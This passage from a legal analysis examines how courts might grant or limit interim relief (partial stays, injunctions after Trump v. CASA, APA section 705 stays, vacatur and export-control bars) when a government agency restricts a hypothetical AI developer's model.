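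The limits that a partial stay leaves in place have to match the danger. If the finding is about hacking or pathogens, "internal use only" is an obvious compromise, because it keeps the model away from criminals. But Developer A's model supposedly automates AI research, so its own laboratory may be the most dangerous place for it. A judge who banned sales and allowed all internal use would block only the less worrying use. It would be better to allow some internal tasks and forbid others, for example by letting staff use the model to fix bugs but not to train its successor.

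As conditions of the stay, the company could keep records of every use, admit government testers, and report any breach within a day. It could also agree that the stay ends automatically if it breaks a condition. These measures reduce the risk only if somebody can spot a problem and stop it in time, so they don't help once the weights are public. They also require time and technical help that a district court may not have.

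A bond from Developer A could not cover a $10 trillion loss, but a payment could cover most of the company's own loss. Bray describes "no-injunction bonds", under which a defendant promises to pay for the harm that the plaintiff suffers without an injunction. If Congress authorised the Department to compensate developers whose orders a court later struck down, most of Developer A's loss would no longer be irreparable. The judge could then leave the order in place with much less unfairness to the company, and the prospect of paying would give the Department a reason to be careful.

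Rule 65 lets a judge expedite a case by combining the injunction hearing with the trial, so that she decides the whole case at once. Bray considers this a near-perfect substitute for a preliminary injunction sought only to get an early answer. It helps a company that is losing customers every week less, and Anthropic's expedited case in Washington still took 200 days.

**Short stays with a renewal date.** Shortening a stay may not, by itself, change the result under the formula. Suppose a four-month stay would save Developer A $2 billion and add a 1-in-3,000 risk. If both harms build up evenly, a one-month stay would save $500 million and add a 1-in-12,000 risk. In both cases, the right side of the formula is two and a half times the left.

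A short stay gives the court a chance to learn more. Bray wants judges to set time limits more often and to ask the parties for milestones that would show whether to extend the order. He cites *Ohio Oil Co. v. Conway*, a 1929 Supreme Court case in which the injunction depended on the plaintiff moving its case along quickly. For Developer A, useful milestones would be a repeat of the Department's tests by an outside laboratory, a check of the usage records, or a rival's release of a similar model.

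Sixty days without a disaster would be a poor milestone, because that period would almost always pass without one whether the risk was 1 in 3,000 or ten times smaller. The judge needs to look for earlier signs of trouble, such as attempts to get around the safeguards.

The judge also has to decide what happens on the sixtieth day if the evidence is still unclear. If the stay lapses unless she renews it, Developer A has to show that continuing is safe enough, and the Department benefits from delaying its tests. If the stay continues unless she ends it, Developer A benefits from delaying its records. She could avoid rewarding delay by ruling against whichever side failed to produce what she had ordered.

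## How far an injunction can reach after Trump v. CASA

A judge who decides to protect Developer A must also decide who else her order protects. Before June 2025, some judges issued universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a measure against anyone, including people who did not sue. The Supreme Court sharply limited that power in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), by a vote of six to three. The decision matters a great deal when a rule covers the whole industry, though it hardly affects an order about one company.

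### The birthright citizenship cases

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognising some children born in the United States as citizens. The order covered children whose mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and whose father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Individuals, organisations and states sued in Maryland, Washington and Massachusetts. In each case a district judge thought the order was probably unlawful and barred officials from applying it to anyone in the country.

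The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the three injunctions so that they protected only the plaintiffs. It did not ask the justices to decide whether the order was constitutional.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett based her majority opinion on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts authority over suits "in equity", the branch of English law that developed the injunction. Under a 1999 precedent, *Grupo Mexicano*, the Act allows only remedies that resemble what the English equity court offered at the time. Barrett found that those remedies typically covered only the parties to a case. American courts issued no universal injunctions for more than a century after the founding, and the first may date from 1963. She cited a study that found 127 between 1963 and 2023, 96 of them under the four presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden.

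The plaintiffs compared the universal injunction to the "bill of peace", a procedure that let an English judge settle a dispute for a whole group, such as a lord's tenants. Barrett replied that those groups were small and that the result bound every member, win or lose. She thought the bill of peace had developed into the modern class action, which has safeguards that a universal injunction lacks.

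A court may still give "complete relief" to the people who sued, even if others also benefit. Barrett's example was a neighbour who plays loud music at night. The only way to give the plaintiff relief is to order the neighbour to turn it down, which helps the whole street, although only the plaintiff can enforce the order. By contrast, a pregnant woman who challenged the citizenship order had complete relief once the government had to treat her own child as a citizen.

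The states' case was harder to resolve. They argued that families move between states, and that a state could not run benefit programmes if a child's citizenship depended on where the child was born. Barrett left that argument to the lower courts. She added that complete relief is "the maximum a court can provide", so a judge may give less.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that history supported relief for people who had not sued. Some American courts in the 19th century let a single taxpayer block a tax for an entire community. In 1913 the Supreme Court temporarily barred enforcement of a newspaper law against publishers who had not sued. Sotomayor also pointed out that English equity courts could not issue injunctions against the Crown or its officers, so a strict historical test would rule out even the ordinary injunctions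 against officials that the majority accepted. In a separate dissent, Jackson warned that the government could now keep acting unlawfully toward anyone who had not yet sued.

The majority did not decide whether states could sue on behalf of their residents, whether an organisation's unnamed members could benefit from an injunction, or whether the APA lets courts cancel an agency's action for everyone.

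### When an injunction harms the government

To get its partial stay, the government had to show irreparable harm. Barrett held that it had, because a universal injunction improperly intrudes on the executive branch and prevents it from enforcing its policies against people outside the lawsuit. The government did not have to show that the citizenship order was lawful, because the issue was whether the judges had exceeded their own power. Sotomayor replied that officials suffer no harm when a court makes them follow settled law.

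An injunction for Developer A alone would leave the government free to act against everyone else, so it is unclear whether Barrett's reasoning applies. D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about this in *Kingdom v. Trump* (2026). A district judge had renewed an injunction that required federal prisons to keep providing medical care to the plaintiffs while he considered a challenge to a new policy. On 17 June, Judges Karen Henderson and Justin Walker suspended the injunction. They thought he had renewed it only to give himself more time, without applying the usual test, and they cited *CASA* on the harm to the government.

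Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, writing that other panels of the court had limited *CASA*'s reasoning to universal injunctions and had refused to assume that every injunction irreparably harms the government. The government also had not appealed the original injunction or its three earlier renewals.

Barrett's explanation supports Pillard because it concerned enforcement against people who had not sued. But Barrett also quoted a much broader, older statement that a state suffers irreparable injury "any time" a court blocks its statutes. In Washington, Developer A's chances may therefore depend on which three judges hear the appeal. Developer A should ask for no more relief than it needs. If the district judge wants time to study the evidence, she would do better to issue a temporary restraining order under the ordinary four-part test than to improvise a pause.

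### One company, or every company

The order in Developer A's case names only that company. An injunction against enforcing it gives Developer A full relief and protects no other developer, so the dispute over universal injunctions does not arise. The injunction also applies nationwide, because, as Barrett explained, a universal injunction differs from an ordinary one in whom it protects, not where it applies. The Department could still cite *CASA* if Developer A asked for more relief than it needs, such as a ban on any future finding about its models.

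Suppose instead that the Department issues a rule banning the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a test, and five developers have such models. If only Developer A sues and wins an injunction, the rule still binds the other four. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one bank challenges a rule on how much capital all banks must hold. Relief limited to the parties would free only that bank.

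The other four developers cannot simply rely on Developer A's victory. A private party that loses an issue in one case sometimes cannot argue it again against a different opponent. Barrett noted that this rule does not apply against the United States, so the government can lose to Developer A and then make the same argument against Developer B.

This gives Developer A a commercial reason to ask for narrow relief. It would be the only company able to release an advanced model, perhaps for months, and the judge might have to consider how that head start would affect its rivals. Developer B would have a strong reason to file its own suit within days.

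Since *CASA*, courts have been inconsistent about whether businesses can get nationwide injunctions. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky issued one against a rule on personal financial data, in a case brought by Forcht Bank. But the Federal Circuit removed the nationwide scope of an injunction that importers had won against President Trump's tariffs, months before the Supreme Court held the tariffs unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) describes both cases. The tariff case is the better guide to a threshold rule, because an injunction covering only Developer A would let it release its model whether or not its rivals can release theirs.

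### Hosts, customers and makers of derived models

A finding about one model can also bind companies other than its developer. The statute might forbid cloud companies to run the model, customers to buy it, and other firms to distribute adapted versions. An injunction that protected only the developer would then be nearly useless, because the developer could offer the model but nobody could legally host or buy it.

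*In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni 2026) argues that the Supreme Court said almost nothing about what makes relief complete or what makes narrower relief unworkable. Sohoni distinguishes two situations. In the first, relief is indivisible, as with a border wall, which the government either builds or doesn't. In the second, a court could draft a narrower order, but it would not work in practice. In a concurrence, Justice Clarence Thomas wanted a strict test, under which an order may benefit people who are not parties to the case only if it is "all but impossible" to help the plaintiff alone.

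For Developer A, the most useful test is probably whether its own injury would continue if the government could still punish the other company. No court is known to have applied that test to a capability determination, but it would give results like these:

| Other company | Would Developer A's injury continue? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that runs the model for Developer A | Yes, because the model would go offline | Injunction covers the hosting |
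| Customer that buys access from Developer A | Yes, because the sale would be lost | Injunction covers the purchase |
| Firm that pays Developer A to adapt the model | Partly, through lost fees | Uncertain |
| Firm that adapts weights anyone can download free | Hardly | The firm has to sue |

The judge could forbid the Department to penalise anyone for hosting or buying the model from Developer A while the case continues, without giving the cloud company any orders. The Department could still act against the same cloud company for running somebody else's copy. The protection therefore depends on a connection with Developer A, which also answers the objection that the order is in effect a universal injunction.

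Judge Lin's injunction against Hegseth's announcement similarly protected the Pentagon's contractors. They had not sued, but Anthropic would have gained little from an injunction that left them under threat.

However, an injunction does not force a cloud company to host the model, and a cautious one might refuse because it fears penalties if an appeals court later lifts the injunction. Developer A should therefore ask its main hosts to join the lawsuit, which would also remove any doubt about whether the injunction protects them.

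If a safety group persuades a court to block the release of a model that the Department has cleared, the court probably cannot limit the relief to the group's members, because they would not be safe from a model that everyone else could download. The injunction would have to keep the model from the public altogether, and *CASA* would probably allow that.

### Class actions

Developers that want an injunction to cover the whole industry can still try a class action. Rule 23(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a few plaintiffs represent a group when the government has acted on grounds that apply to all of it. The group must be too large for everyone to join the lawsuit. Its members' claims must raise common questions, and the representatives must have typical claims and protect the others' interests.

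The citizenship dispute returned to the Supreme Court through a class action. In July 2025, Judge Joseph Laplante of New Hampshire certified a nationwide class of affected children and blocked Trump's executive order. According to Reason, his ruling was well grounded in Rule 23. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2026, as JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling* reported. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for five justices that the order violated the Citizenship Clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara*. Because that holding concerns citizenship, it is a weak guide to when judges should certify a class of AI companies.

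Other courts have been less receptive. A short Eighth Circuit ruling in January appeared to make broad injunctions harder to obtain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Post-CASA, Class Injunctions Face Heavy Burdens* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Class Action Workaround Undermines Universal Injunction Decision* (2026) described district courts as confused about what they may do.

Part of the confusion is about whether judges can protect a proposed class before certifying it, which can take months. Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters in *CASA* all expected judges to do so, and Sohoni points out that the majority did not dispute this. The argument against it is that members of an uncertified class are not yet parties, and *CASA* generally forbids relief for nonparties. Justice Samuel Alito warned that the universal injunction will return if judges certify classes carelessly.

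Five AI developers would struggle to qualify as a class. Judges often look for about 40 members, and five companies can sue together instead. Their claims may also differ, because each model has its own test results. A class of several thousand firms that build products on the restricted model would be more plausible. But a judgment for the government would bind the whole class, and members of a Rule 23(b)(2) class have no automatic right to leave.

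### Associations, states and parallel lawsuits

A few competitors can act together more easily through a trade association, which can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. In Maine, the American Hospital Association won a nationwide injunction against federal approvals under a drug-rebate pilot programme. In 2026 the First Circuit upheld another nationwide injunction in a research funding case that the Association of American Medical Colleges had helped bring.

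An association of AI companies should still name the members that need protection, because the government disputes whether unnamed members can benefit from an injunction. Competitors may also disagree about the case, since a developer whose model falls just below the threshold may be happy for the rule to stay in force.

**States** have kept broad injunctions in the citizenship cases since *CASA*. The Ninth Circuit upheld a universal injunction for Washington and other states, and the First Circuit largely did the same in the Massachusetts case. Both courts accepted that a narrower order would leave the states with costs, because children move between states. To get similar relief against an AI rule, a state would need a comparable injury of its own. A state whose hospital system relied on the model might have one, but an order letting those hospitals use it would probably be complete relief.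 Justice Alito also warned that states could use lawsuits on behalf of their residents to get around *CASA*.

The remaining option is for every developer to sue separately, which is practical for large companies but expensive for small ones, and the results may conflict. In a 2026 challenge to a military service policy, the D.C. Circuit kept an injunction for the named plaintiffs who were already serving and lifted it for the others. Justice Kavanaugh expected many such cases to reach the Supreme Court, which would then decide whether a major rule applies nationwide until final judgment.

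The Congressional Research Service counted 34 nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration in the roughly five months before *CASA*. A year later, 14 remained in force, two had become class-wide injunctions, and two protected only the named plaintiffs. Judges issued new nationwide injunctions in 16 further cases during that year. In almost all of them, the judge considered *CASA* and concluded that complete relief required a nationwide order. The monthly rate of new injunctions fell by about four-fifths. Besides *CASA*, possible causes include fewer executive orders and different choices by plaintiffs' lawyers.

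### Should one judge be able to suspend a safety rule for everyone?

The argument for nationwide relief is strong when the rule itself is unlawful. If Congress never gave the Department power to set a threshold, the threshold is unlawful for all five developers, and a small company should not have to obey it just because it cannot afford a lawsuit. Uneven relief also makes little sense as safety policy, because the first developer to be exempted may be the one with the best lawyers rather than the safest model.

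However, plaintiffs can choose a court where they expect a friendly judge, and under the old practice a single win could suspend a rule for everyone. Suppose five developers each sue in a different court with a 40% chance of success. If the outcomes were independent, at least one developer would win about 92% of the time, which could suspend the rule for all five. With separate relief, only the winners would be protected, on average two of the five. The outcomes would not be independent, because the lawsuits would raise similar arguments, but repeated attempts would still favour the developers.

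Reiter thinks judge-shopping is the real problem. When companies challenge the same agency decision in several appeals courts, a judicial panel picks one of those courts at random, as it has for nearly 40 years. Reiter suggests that Congress could extend this system to district courts. The developers would then have less control over who heard the case, though a single judge would still decide for the whole country.

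Random selection doesn't give the judge more information about the developers. Posner's formula would give the same answer for five similar developers as for one if suspending the rule for all five saved five times as much money and added five times as much risk, as it might. But the judge has seen evidence about Developer A's model and safeguards, and she may know nothing about the other four, one of which might be about to publish its weights.

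The scope of relief should therefore depend partly on why the rule is probably unlawful. Broad relief is easier to justify if the Department had no power to make the rule, because that defect is the same for everyone. If the Department's tests overstated what Developer A's model can do, the judge has no good reason to exempt other developers' models.

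## Section 705 stays and vacatur: suspending a finding for everyone

*CASA* limits the orders a judge can give to officials. A stay or vacatur instead removes the legal force of the agency's action, and the majority said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether the APA allows vacatur. Developer A might therefore free the whole industry from a threshold rule by asking for a section 705 stay instead of an injunction. Whether that works depends mostly on the meaning of "set aside" in section 706 of the APA, which tells courts to set aside agency actions they find unlawful. Some judges think this means cancelling the action for everyone, while others think it may only mean ignoring the action in the case at hand.

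### Two readings of "set aside"

Until recently, courts rarely discussed the phrase "set aside." They have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first Trump administration's Justice Department formally objected to the practice in 2018, and the Biden administration took the same position. In November 2022 Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar, the government's chief advocate at the Supreme Court, argued in *United States v. Texas* that a court may set aside a rule only for the parties to the lawsuit.

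Chief Justice Roberts called the government's argument "fairly radical" and said that judges on the D.C. Circuit, where he used to sit, vacated rules "five times before breakfast". According to Blank Rome's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*, Justice Alito asked for more scholarship on the question because the law review article behind the government's argument was only two years old.

Law professor John Harrison's *Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2020) argues that section 706 does not deal with remedies at all. On his reading, a court sets an unlawful action aside by refusing to decide the case according to it. Judges treat unconstitutional statutes in much the same way. A judge who thinks a criminal law is unconstitutional dismisses the charge, but the law stays on the books.

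The Supreme Court decided *Texas* in 2023 on another ground. In a concurrence joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, Justice Gorsuch doubted whether the APA allows vacatur. Kennelly (2025), in *City of Chicago v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, summarised his reasons. Gorsuch noted that section 703 mentions declaratory judgments and injunctions, which suggests that Congress put the remedies there. He also doubted that Congress meant to overturn the practice of deciding cases only for the parties. Still, he did not think the question was "open and shut".

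Critics of vacatur also point out that section 706 tells courts to set aside "agency action, findings, and conclusions". Judges normally disregard a mistaken finding rather than cancel it, so the critics argue that "set aside" means disregard. This argument is a problem for Developer A because a capability determination is a finding, but the determination is also an agency action if it has legal consequences.

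Justice Kavanaugh defended vacatur in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), a case about the fees banks may charge. He relied on decades of precedent and on a 1933 legal dictionary that defined "set aside" as "cancel, annul, or revoke". He thought section 703 concerned where and how to sue, and quoted Mila Sohoni, a law professor and one of the main defenders of vacatur, on this point.

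Courts could decide the matter by looking at history, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that section 706 codified how courts already reviewed agencies in 1946. Supporters of vacatur start with the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let courts "set aside, annul, or suspend" decisions of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. They say that courts came to review agencies much as an appeals court reviews a trial court, by examining the record and cancelling wrong decisions.

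The comparison is weak in one respect, because cancelling a trial court's judgment usually affects few people beyond the parties, while cancelling an agency's rule can affect a whole industry. A critic could also say that "set aside" must mean something different from "annul" if Congress used both. Even so, the Hepburn Act is good evidence that courts could act directly on an agency's decision long before the APA. Together with the later practice, it makes cancellation the more convincing reading.

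### Plaintiffs the agency does not regulate

If courts can only ignore a rule, some plaintiffs who win may get nothing. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of fishermen who think a rule on wastewater is too lenient. The agency regulates the companies that discharge the water, so a promise not to enforce the rule against the fishermen would not help them. Nachmany (2025), in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, points out this consequence without taking a side on what "set aside" means. Kavanaugh also gave this consequence as one of his main reasons for defending vacatur.

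A safety group would be in the same position as the fishermen if the Commerce Department cleared a dangerous model, because exempting the group from the clearance would not help it.

Notice & Comment's *APA Vacatur and the Complete-Relief Principle* proposes, as a compromise, that a court may vacate an action only when the plaintiff needs vacatur for complete relief. The safety group could then probably have the clearance vacated, but Developer A could not have a threshold rule vacated for everyone, because an exemption for its own models would be enough. That result seems lopsided, but it follows from what each plaintiff needs. The compromise would bring relief under the APA close to what *CASA* allows.

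### From the final remedy to the interim one

If a court can cancel a rule for everyone at the end of a case, suspending it for everyone during the case is a smaller step. Just Security notes that the Fifth Circuit reasoned this way when it stayed a Biden administration rule. The two provisions were next to each other in the original APA, as sections 10(d) and 10(e). But if a court can only exempt the plaintiff at the end, a universal stay would give Developer A's rivals more before judgment than they could get after it.

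Supporters of universal stays also rely on the wording of section 705, which lets a court postpone "the effective date of an agency action". They argue that an action has only one effective date, and that a court has not postponed that date if the agency can still apply the action to somebody. The preceding sentence of section 705 lets an agency postpone its own action, and no one disputes that it can do so for everyone. The official who now leads the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel helped write an earlier piece taking the same view, according to Just Security.

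The critics' best answer comes from the same section, which lets a court act only "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury". Developer A will have proved only its own injury, so they argue that a stay that also protects four rivals goes further than necessary. Just Security replies that these words govern when a court may grant a stay, not how broad it can be.

That reply isn't fully convincing, because "to the extent" ordinarily describes how much of something is allowed. The argument about a single effective date is also weaker than it looks, since agencies often give small companies longer to comply than large ones. But the limiting words don't mention the parties, and they could also require a judge to suspend only the harmful part of a rule or to end the stay once the danger of injury has passed.

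Both sides also rely on older cases. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court said that Congress mainly intended section 705 to reflect the law under *Scripps-Howard*, the 1942 radio case. The government has cited *Scripps-Howard* to argue that stays are among a court's traditional powers, which *CASA* limits to relief for the parties. Its opponents note that Frankfurter compared a stay of an agency's order to a stay of a lower court's judgment, which suspends the judgment itself. *Scripps-Howard* offers little help to either side on industry-wide rules, because the order in that case concerned a single radio station.

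The government also cites *Starbucks*, in which the Supreme Court read a labour statute as leaving the traditional test for injunctions in place. But that statute did not mention postponing the effective date of an agency's action. *Starbucks* is therefore more useful for determining what a movant must prove than whom a stay protects.

Section 705 may be best read as allowing, but not requiring, a judge to suspend a rule for everyone. It also allows orders "to preserve status or rights", which can protect one company. Some judges have used it that way since *CASA* without saying that they lacked the power to suspend a rule for everyone.

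### How courts have ruled since CASA

Lower courts have mostly sided with Kavanaugh. In December 2025 the government told Chief Judge Lance Walker, a federal judge in Maine, that *CASA* barred universal relief in the hospitals' challenge to the drug-rebate programme. He disagreed, because *CASA* had left the APA question open and Kavanaugh had written in his concurrence in that case that judges could still "preliminarily" set aside a rule. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports that Walker also relied on the First Circuit's refusal to limit APA relief to the identified members of an association.

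Kennelly had reached the same conclusion in Chicago six weeks earlier. Three local governments, Chicago, Denver and Pima County in Arizona, had won an order that stopped the government from ending the Shelter and Services Program, a grant programme. The government asked him to confirm that the order covered only those three. He refused because vacatur would be the normal remedy if they won the case, and he noted that nearly every court to consider the question since *CASA* had agreed.

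The judge was defending a preliminary injunction, but he justified its breadth by pointing to his power to stay or set aside the agency's action. An appeals court could reply that *CASA* governs injunctions even if he could have issued a different order. Reiter makes a related point about Kavanaugh's concurrence, which uses "set aside" to describe interim relief, although those words appear in section 706, not section 705. If Developer A's lawyers want universal relief, they should therefore ask for a stay of the rule and cite section 705 by name.

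Seeking a stay under section 705 can also save challengers money. In *Cabrera*, an early case against the Department of Labor after *CASA*, the judge issued a universal section 705 stay without a bond, because the APA does not require one. Crowell & Moring's *Meet the New Nationwide Injunction, Same as the Old Nationwide Injunction* expected the government to appeal.

In *Venezuelan Association of Massachusetts v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (Gorton, 2026), several organisations challenged new policies on work permits and asylum. One policy let officials reject an asylum application, and in some cases start deportation proceedings, if the applicant did not pay a yearly fee within 30 days. On 5 August, Gorton, a district judge in Boston, stayed those penalties for everyone because he thought the agency had probably needed to ask for public comment before adopting them.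 He refused to stay the other policies.

Gorton held that *CASA* does not limit relief under the APA, but added that a judge with the power to grant universal relief need not use it. He quoted Gorsuch's warning that such relief "strains our separation of powers". He thought universal relief was appropriate here because the fault was in how the agency had made the policy, and so did not depend on who was suing. Developer A could use this reasoning if the Department had adopted a threshold rule without asking for comment, but the reasoning would fit badly if the only fault was a mistake in testing Developer A's model.

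**The protected status cases** show that a few plaintiffs can win protection for thousands of others. Seven Syrians sued over the end of their country's status, and the judge's order protected about 6,100 people until the Supreme Court reversed it. In the Venezuelan case, *National TPS Alliance v. Noem* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend a final ruling that set aside the government's decisions nationwide. More than 600,000 people relied on the protection, and the judges thought it was impossible to design narrower relief.

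That explanation would not easily apply to AI. The government gives protected status to a country's nationals as a group, but it could readily exempt one developer from a threshold rule. A developer seeking universal relief would therefore have to rely on the wording of the APA instead of arguing that narrower relief would not work.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling had little practical effect, because the Supreme Court suspended the judgment weeks later without discussing who could benefit from vacatur. The case is still pending. In July 2026 the government petitioned the Supreme Court in National TPS Alliance (2026) to review a later Ninth Circuit judgment from January.

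When Kennelly refused in March 2026 to suspend his order about Myanmar, he did not rule on who could benefit from it. He mentioned that the six plaintiffs had asked him a week earlier to certify a class. They may have done so in case a higher court limited section 705 relief to the parties. Developers too numerous to sue together could take the same precaution.

It is hard to tell how many lawyers have switched from injunctions to stays. The Congressional Research Service found that a year after *CASA*, vacatur alone had replaced two of the 34 nationwide injunctions that judges had issued against the second Trump administration before that decision. One case concerned cuts at the agency that runs the government's foreign broadcasters, and the other an Energy Department policy on university grants. But the count left out stays that came without an injunction, so it can't show how often new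 plaintiffs used section 705. Some of the fall in new nationwide injunctions may be due to lawyers asking for stays instead.

### What the Supreme Court has left open

As of early December 2026, the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the scope of section 705 or the meaning of "set aside". It had an opportunity in June, when it reversed the section 705 orders for Syrians and Haitians in *Mullin v. Doe*. It reversed them because the immigration statute barred most of the claims and the remaining claim, of racial discrimination, would probably fail.

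According to Just Security, there may well be five votes to keep vacatur. Roberts, Kavanaugh and Jackson all resisted the government's argument against it at oral argument in 2022, and Sotomayor and Kagan, who dissented in *CASA*, seem unlikely to narrow the remedy further. But questions at oral argument are weak evidence of how a justice will vote, and the justices could accept vacatur at the end of a case while limiting stays before judgment. Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* reported Sohoni's view that upending the APA's remedies after nearly eight decades would be hugely significant.

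Congress could settle the question first. At least one bill would limit vacatur to the parties, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead authorise courts to "vacate" or "annul" entire agency actions. An AI statute could use either approach for capability determinations alone. Even Harrison thought a court's power to vacate depends on the form of the proceeding, so a statute with its own review procedure might answer the question without changing the APA.

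### One model or every model

The effect of vacatur depends on what the agency did. The Congressional Research Service compares a student loan rule, which can affect millions of borrowers, with a permit that affects only the company seeking it. A court cancels both in the same way, but the results are very different. The same should be true of stays:

| Action | If a stay works for everyone | If a stay protects only the plaintiff |
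|---|---|---|
| Order against Developer A's model | The order binds nobody, including cloud hosts and customers | Developer A is free, and others only as far as it needs |
| Threshold rule for all developers | Every developer is free, including those with untested models | Only developers that sued are free |
| Clearance of a model, challenged by a safety group | The clearance has no effect | Little useful relief, unless the court makes an exception |

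For the order against Developer A, the dispute over "set aside" matters mainly to other companies that handle the model. A universal stay would protect a cloud host without the careful drafting that an injunction needs. It would not affect any orders that apply to other developers' models.

Deciding whether to suspend a threshold rule is much harder, because suspending it may allow the release of models that nobody has assessed. Suppose eight developers have powerful models, and the Department has tested five of them. Each tested model would add a 1-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe if its developer were allowed to release it. Each of the other three has a 90% chance of adding a similar risk and a 10% chance of adding a 1-in-1,000 risk.

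On average, an untested model would then add 0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 6,900. The three untested models together would add about 1 in 2,300, compared with 1 in 4,000 for the five tested ones. Nearly two-thirds of the added risk would therefore come from models for which the judge has no test results. These figures are invented, and a judge would probably not have even rough estimates for the untested models.

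Developer A can agree to keep records and admit government testers as conditions of its stay, but the untested developers that never joined the lawsuit would have made no such agreement. A judge could address this by suspending the rule only for developers that accept the same conditions and submit their models for testing. Section 705 allows stays "on such conditions as may be required", which seems broad enough to permit this, though no court is known to have tried it with an AI rule.

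She could also suspend only part of the rule, as Gorton did with the asylum policies. If the rule requires developers to test their models and forbids the release of those that score too high, she could stay the ban and leave the testing duty in force. While the case proceeds, the government would then keep learning what the models can do. Such a stay would not prevent a dangerous release, but the test results would make it easier to justify an emergency order against a particular model.

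A Department worried about universal stays has a reason to assess models one at a time. If it issues five separate orders instead of one rule, a stay of one order leaves the other four in force, whatever "set aside" means. The Department would then have to justify each order with evidence about that model, which takes longer but is what a developer would want anyway.

The debate could also matter less depending on where the case is heard. Lubbers, in *Universal Injunctions Are Severely Limited, But What About Universal Vacatur?*, cites Jonathan Adler's observation that relief for one party in the D.C. Circuit often works like nationwide relief. That court can hear challenges to most federal rules, so other companies can sue there and rely on its precedent. This helps less with interim relief, because Developer B would still have to prove its own irreparable harm, and a short order granting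 Developer A a stay might explain too little for Developer B to rely on.

### When a court leaves a flawed finding in force

Winning the case does not guarantee vacatur. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), nuclear fuel companies challenged the fees the Commission charged to cover its budget. The Commission had exempted non-profit educational institutions partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium, said it could not pass on the cost either, but the Commission refused to lower its fee.

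The D.C. Circuit held that the Commission had not adequately explained the difference, but left the fees in force while the Commission tried again. Lawyers call this remand without vacatur. Cancelling the fees would have forced the Commission to refund the money, and it might never have been able to collect it later. The D.C. Circuit did something similar with Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, in August 2026.

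Under *Allied-Signal*, a court considers how serious the agency's mistake is, and therefore how much doubt it casts on the decision, as well as the disruption from "an interim change that may itself be changed". A court is more likely to leave a decision in force if the agency can probably justify it with a better explanation and if vacating it would cause serious problems in the meantime.

Both considerations could help the Department. Suppose its tests of Developer A's model were sound, but the Department failed to explain its choice of threshold. It could probably supply the explanation within weeks, but if the court vacated the order and Developer A published the model's weights before then, a corrected order would come too late. A judge would therefore have good reason to leave the finding in force.

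Developer A would have a better claim to vacatur if the Department had no power to issue the order or had tested the wrong version of the model, because no explanation could repair either defect. Failure to hold a hearing is harder to classify. The Department could hold one quickly, but the developer's answers might change the result, so a judge should not assume that the finding would survive.

Some judges think remand without vacatur is unlawful. Under Section 706, a court "shall" set aside unlawful action, and Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit argued in *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994) that this leaves courts no choice but to vacate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, but lower courts generally accept the practice in limited circumstances.

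Leaving a rule in force also gives the agency little reason to hurry. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had not justified its rules on payments between telephone companies for calls to internet providers, but left them in force. Six years later the FCC still had not given a proper legal basis for them. In *In re Core Communications* (2008), the court set a deadline and said it would vacate the rules if the FCC missed it. An AI model would be obsolete long before six years had passed, so Developer A could win its case and gain almost nothing.

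Remand without vacatur could leave Developer A worse off than it was during the case. If Developer A had used its model for eight months under a section 705 stay and the court then remanded the finding without vacating it, the stay would normally expire when the review ended, and the restrictions would return. Developer A should therefore ask the court in advance to vacate the finding, or at least to keep the interim protection in place while the Department reconsiders.

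A judge worried about the danger could vacate the finding but delay the effect for, say, 60 days. The Department would have time to correct a simple mistake, and the finding would lapse if it did not. This is fairer to the developer than an open-ended remand, because the agency that made the mistake bears the consequences of delay. It works less well if proper testing takes longer than 60 days, in which case the Department should have to explain what remains to be done and ask for more time.

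## When a statute limits or bars interim relief

Congress can take away a court's power to suspend an agency's action, or make that power harder to use. It has largely done so for export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to force two AI models off the market. A bill in the House would bar nearly all court relief during the first weeks of an emergency order against a model.

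### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the Department's actions under the Act are exempt from most of the APA, including all of its judicial review provisions. A company therefore cannot seek a stay under section 705 or vacatur under section 706, or argue that the Department's decision was arbitrary and capricious.

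A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the Department violated the Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar such claims. It can also argue that the Department exceeded its authority (an *ultra vires* claim). A judge can grant a preliminary injunction on either ground, because that power does not come from the APA.

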